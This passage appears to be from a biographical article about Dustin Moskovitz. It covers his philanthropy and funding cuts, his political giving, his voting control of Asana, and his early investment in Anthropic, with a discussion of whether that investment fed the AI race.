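Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* argued about whether the grant helped create the company that OpenAI became. One, who had reviewed messages from 2016, thought that without the money OpenAI would probably have raised funds elsewhere and set up its for-profit arm somewhat sooner. Another compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of winning. At those odds, $30 million would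 give a laboratory with no other money a 26 percent chance of a breakthrough, but would add almost nothing for a laboratory that could already spend $1 billion. OpenAI's first funders had promised up to $1 billion, though they might not have paid all of it. The grant therefore probably made little difference to whether OpenAI survived.

It is harder to tell whether the board seat achieved anything. The commenter who had checked the messages said that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that such influence is difficult to establish. Karnofsky left the board after a few years, and Open Philanthropy had no formal seat after that. According to the New York Times article excerpted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026), Moskovitz fell out with OpenAI's leaders as OpenAI became more of a business.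 By then Amodei and several colleagues had left to found Anthropic, in which Moskovitz became an early investor.

### Dependence on one couple

The same article calls Moskovitz the biggest funder of nonprofits devoted to AI safety. The main criticism of his giving is that small fields like this one depend too heavily on what he and Tuna will support. An organisation that loses their funding may not find another funder, and others may avoid work they expect the couple to dislike.

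Good Ventures gave the critics a clear example in 2024, when it withdrew from several causes. It wanted to concentrate on "a more manageable number of strategies" that its leaders believed in and had time to engage with. It did not publish a full list of the causes it was leaving. A commenter in *An update from Good Ventures*, a forum discussion of the decision, listed the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, and "digital minds", the question of whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration.

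The research organisation Rethink Priorities had relied on Good Ventures to fund much of its recent work on invertebrates and wild animals. Another funder agreed to support its insect research through 2026, but other projects had no secure replacement funding, according to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*. Open Philanthropy apologised to the grantees for the unpleasant surprise.

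Moskovitz wrote in the forum discussion that some of the work had drawbacks besides the expense, and that these affected effective altruism as a whole as well as him and Tuna. He gave the example of research on digital minds, which might lead people to think that AI safety was about conscious machines turning on humanity, as in the *Terminator* films. He later took back part of that comment because he felt readers had misunderstood it.

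Some commenters suspected that "limited capacity" was a polite way of saying the couple did not believe in the work. Moskovitz objected to describing the problem as public relations. He wanted other donors to help fund these causes and to share the work of making decisions and defending them.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued more broadly that since about mid-2023 Open Philanthropy had required grants to pose an obviously low risk to the couple's reputation, and that important but controversial work had suffered. This account comes from a short summary by Longterm Wiki, which does not describe Open Philanthropy's written response to Habryka. His claim is plausible given what Moskovitz said about costs, but hard to test because organisations do not normally publish the grants they decide against.

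Part of this criticism has a strong reply. Moskovitz and Tuna have no duty to fund every cause their advisers like, and the fields would be smaller without them. One commenter wrote in *An update from Good Ventures* that Moskovitz had given more to the commenter's favourite causes than anyone else on Earth. Open Philanthropy also often avoided providing too large a share of a grantee's budget, and the couple's organisations cap their support for GiveWell's operating expenses at 20 percent.

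None of this helps a group whose only large donor leaves. More donors would help, and the 2024 decision led Open Philanthropy to look for them sooner than it had planned. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, the new donors have so far given mostly to global health, which already had many other funders. They have probably done less for the small fields that need them most.

Good Ventures later reversed part of its decision and became willing to consider work on digital minds again, along with a wider range of AI policy proposals from the political right.

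### Political donations

Moskovitz and Tuna had given only about $10,000 to federal candidates before 2016, when he announced that they would spend $20 million to help Hillary Clinton and other Democrats defeat Donald Trump. He said that they were uneasy about large donors' influence on elections but considered Trump too dangerous to ignore. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that tracks donors, lists $18.5 million from Moskovitz and $7.9 million from Tuna that year, more than he had announced. He gave about $24 million to support Joe Biden in 2020 and at least $10 million to support Kamala Harris in 2024. Some lists show about $45 million from "Asana" in the 2020 cycle and $38 million in 2024 because they group gifts from a company's employees, owners and their families under the company's name. The 2020 total came almost entirely from Moskovitz and Tuna, so adding it to his personal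 donations would count much of the same money twice.

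## Asana chair, foundation director and early Anthropic investor, 2025 to 2026

Moskovitz no longer runs Asana, but he still controls it. Asana's 2026 proxy statement lists him as chair of the board, with a term as director ending in 2027, and as a director of the Good Ventures Foundation. His page on Asana's website is headed "Board Member & Advisor", although the text below also lists him as chair. The proxy statement is more reliable, since the web page dates the start of his presidency to December 2019, ten months late. "Advisor" may be a fair description of his work, because he had said he wanted to concentrate on product and AI strategy. Open Philanthropy listed him as a board member in 2025, shortly before it became Coefficient Giving.

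D'Angelo and Cohler, Moskovitz's former Facebook colleagues, left Asana's board at the annual meeting on 8 June 2026, each after more than 16 years. Norrington, the lead independent director, left with them. Asana's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) attributes the departures to "an orderly process of Board refreshment" and reports no disagreements. Companies usually word such notices this way, so the wording reveals little about why the directors left.

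The board shrank from ten members to seven. Asana counts four of them as independent, and the other three are Moskovitz, Rosenstein and Rogers.

### Control of Asana

Moskovitz can outvote all other shareholders combined. The table shows how, using Asana's figures for 23 March 2026, with shares and votes in millions.

| | Class A | Class B | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All shares | 165.3 | 75.9 | 241.1 |
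| Moskovitz's shares | 63.8 | 66.0 | 129.8 |
| His part of the shares | 38.6% | 87.0% | 53.8% |
| All votes | 165.3 | 758.9 | 924.2 |
| Votes attached to his shares | 63.8 | 660.3 | 724.1 |
| Votes he cannot direct | 38.1 | 0 | 38.1 |
| Votes he controls | 25.7 | 660.3 | 686.0 |

Moskovitz's shares carry 78.3 percent of Asana's votes, but he controls only 74.2 percent because the company has the right to vote some of them. He granted that right permanently when he bought 19.3 million new shares from Asana in 2022, and it also covers any shares that he or his affiliates acquired later. By March 2026, later purchases had brought the total to 38.1 million shares.

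Asana must vote these shares in the same proportions as the Class A shares whose votes Moskovitz does not control. If 70 percent of those votes went against a proposal, for example, Asana would cast 26.6 million of his votes against it and 11.4 million in favour, whatever he wanted.

The limit stops him from buying more control but takes away very little of what he already had. If every other shareholder opposed him, he would still win by 686 million votes to 238 million. His Class B shares alone carry 71 percent of the votes, so he could sell all his Class A shares and keep control. He could also sell more than half of his Class B shares. If those converted to Class A shares when sold, as is usual, he would need only about 30 million Class B shares, an eighth of the company, to hold a majority of the votes.

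Besides the shares he holds directly, the 129.8 million total includes 46.2 million in a trust that he controls, 2.6 million in a retirement account and 1.7 million that belong to the Good Ventures Foundation. Asana counts the foundation's shares as his because he and Tuna sit on its board.

Moskovitz's exact share of the votes soon changed. By 13 April the number of Class B shares had fallen by 6.35 million, to 69.5 million. Holders can convert Class B shares into Class A, but the number of Class A shares rose by only 2.6 million, so conversions cannot fully explain the drop unless Asana was also buying back stock. Moskovitz kept a comfortable majority in any case. He would have had about 72 percent of the votes if he had given up all 6.35 million shares and his other holdings stayed the same, and about 79 percent if the shares all came from other people.

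### What the stake is worth

Asana's shares traded at $9.46 on the afternoon of 2 December 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Asana Drops 8.7% After Filing Q3 2027 Earnings Report* (2026). At that price, the shares Moskovitz held in March were worth about $1.2 billion. The 19.3 million shares he had bought for $350 million in 2022 were worth $182 million.

Asana was worth about $2.2 billion, counting both classes of shares. The same page gives a value of $1.5 billion, which would mean Moskovitz owned four-fifths of the company, but that valuation appears to leave out the Class B shares.

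Asana therefore accounts for about an eighth of his fortune, if Forbes's April estimate of $10.2 billion still holds. Most of the rest presumably comes from Facebook. He has also invested in private companies, including Helion, which is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. The headline of Coacci's November 2025 article mentions a "$20 billion fortune", almost twice the Forbes figure. The two figures roughly agree if the headline includes the $7.9 billion in the couple's foundation, which they can no longer spend on themselves.

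Asana's business was growing slowly. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Asana Q3 2027* (2026) reports revenue of $219 million for the quarter ending in October 2026, a small adjusted profit, and a net retention rate of 97 percent, the same as in January. The company is betting on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and in May it paid $75 million for Stack AI, which makes tools for building them. Rogers told Nolan for *Asana was battered by the AI boom* (2026) that AI products already brought in more than 17 percent of new recurring revenue. But larger rivals such as Salesforce and ServiceNow are building similar tools.

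### The Anthropic investment

Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million. Anthropic (2021) announced the round on 28 May 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led it, and other investors included Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Anthropic did not publish how much each investor paid.

The figure of $500 million often comes up in connection with Moskovitz's stake. Coacci gives it as the size of the stake that Moskovitz and Tuna later moved to a nonprofit. Moskovitz cannot have paid that much in that round, because the whole round raised only a quarter of it. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX separately invested $500 million in Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, led the second round in 2022, and Anthropic did not name Moskovitz among the investors.

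Moskovitz was also an observer on Anthropic's board for a time, so he could attend meetings but not vote. He had given up that role by November 2026, when the New York Times article excerpted by Matrice Jacobine described it as a past one.

In early 2025 he and Tuna transferred their stake to a nonprofit. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, told the Times that they did not want to profit personally from selling the shares on the public market, but he declined to name the nonprofit. According to Coacci, the nonprofit was to reinvest the returns.

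Asana still said in its April 2026 proxy statement, more than a year after the transfer, that Moskovitz "has a minority ownership interest in Anthropic". Asana may have repeated old wording, or he may have kept a few shares. He may also help run the nonprofit, and Asana may treat the nonprofit's shares as partly his, as it does with the foundation's shares in Asana.

The proxy statement mentions Moskovitz's interest in Anthropic because Asana and Anthropic do business with each other. In fiscal 2026 Asana spent $1.1 million on Anthropic's AI services and earned $0.6 million from subscriptions it sold to Anthropic. It also spent $0.3 million with OpenAI, where D'Angelo was a director. These sums are too small to matter much to either Asana or Anthropic.

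The transfer determined who would profit from the shares. Anthropic keeps what its investors paid no matter who owns the stock. The company also still had personal ties to the couple's philanthropy through Karnofsky, who had married Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and was working at the company himself by February 2025.

### The flotation

Anthropic went public on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, raising more than $80 billion in the largest public offering ever. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, puts its value at the offering at $1.5 trillion. Its value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day but fell closer to $1 trillion within nine days, according to Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. The shares then rose from about $83 on 25 November to $113 on 2 December. The stake that Moskovitz and Tuna had given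 away was worth billions of dollars.

In September, Randall (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* that Anthropic was pursuing a stock market debut despite calls for a pause in AI development, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, considered a debut "ill-advised". The timing was awkward for Anthropic because it warned about the dangers of its own technology.

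Moskovitz had already worried in several social media posts that Anthropic, and AI in general, was advancing too quickly for society to control. On the day of the flotation, the Times published a statement in which he said he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". He also said that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and every other frontier AI company should "slow down and stop racing".

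He did not say that investing had been a mistake. He directed his appeal at the whole industry, which makes sense if he believes that one company slowing down alone would only let the others get ahead. But Anthropic can more easily agree with an industry-wide appeal and then ignore it, since it can point to its competitors.

### Did his money help start the race?

Some of the people who might once have welcomed his investment now regard Anthropic as a danger. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". On the day Anthropic went public, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters, demanding a ban on using AI systems to build more powerful ones without human direction. One protester, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety.

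Adler was describing his acquaintances, and a hundred protesters is not many, so this is weak evidence about how most safety researchers see the company. But if they are right about Anthropic, its first investors share some of the responsibility. Anthropic needed a lot of money for computing before it had anything to sell, and Moskovitz helped provide it. The company became one of the leading developers, with more than 5,000 employees, and its competitors now have to keep up with it.

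He could have foreseen some of this. Anthropic said in the 2021 announcement that it would develop "large-scale AI systems" and make them more capable as well as more reliable. Moskovitz also had the example of OpenAI, which had set up a for-profit arm two years after the 2017 grant.

There is still a good case for the investment. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders were not taking safety seriously enough, according to several former employees who spoke to Nolan. They had a safety team before they had a product, and Dario Amodei said in 2021 that they expected to concentrate on research at first. An investor who expected other companies to build powerful AI anyway could reasonably want some of the people building it to be worried about the risks. Even at its second funding round, Anthropic had only about 40 employees, and few people would have predicted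 that it would become a trillion-dollar company.

The race also had other causes. OpenAI was already building large models, and Anthropic would probably have found the money elsewhere, since FTX alone later invested four times as much as the entire first round raised. So it is an exaggeration to say Moskovitz's money started the race. But if other investors would have replaced him, his money also did little for safety, and his most distinctive contribution may have been whatever he said as a board observer.

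Anthropic answers its critics by saying it has tried to create "a race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful as well as to sell products. This would be a strong defence if Anthropic had made other developers much more careful, and if that outweighed the extra speed from adding another strong competitor. Anthropic's safety team and the warning in its prospectus about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" are evidence that it takes the danger seriously, but not that its existence has made the industry as a whole safer.

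The investment looks reasonable given what Moskovitz knew in 2021, though he says its results have been worse than he hoped. He has also funded some of the opposition, since many leaders of the AI safety nonprofits he supports fear that the stock market will push companies like Anthropic to neglect safety.

### Anthropic's donors

The public offering may also change the couple's philanthropy. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their shares, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the offering price, about eleven times Forbes's estimate of Moskovitz's fortune. Many employees plan to give too, but most cannot sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

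Pollard singles out Coefficient Giving as likely to handle some of this money. In July 2026 it increased its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more funding for such work. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the organisation might grow a lot but he did not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role".

New donors could make Coefficient Giving less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. But they would also give Coefficient Giving a reason to want Anthropic's share price to rise while one of its own board members is calling on the company to slow down. The conflict would be greatest in AI safety, where Coefficient Giving could end up using money from Anthropic's shareholders to support groups that want to restrain Anthropic.
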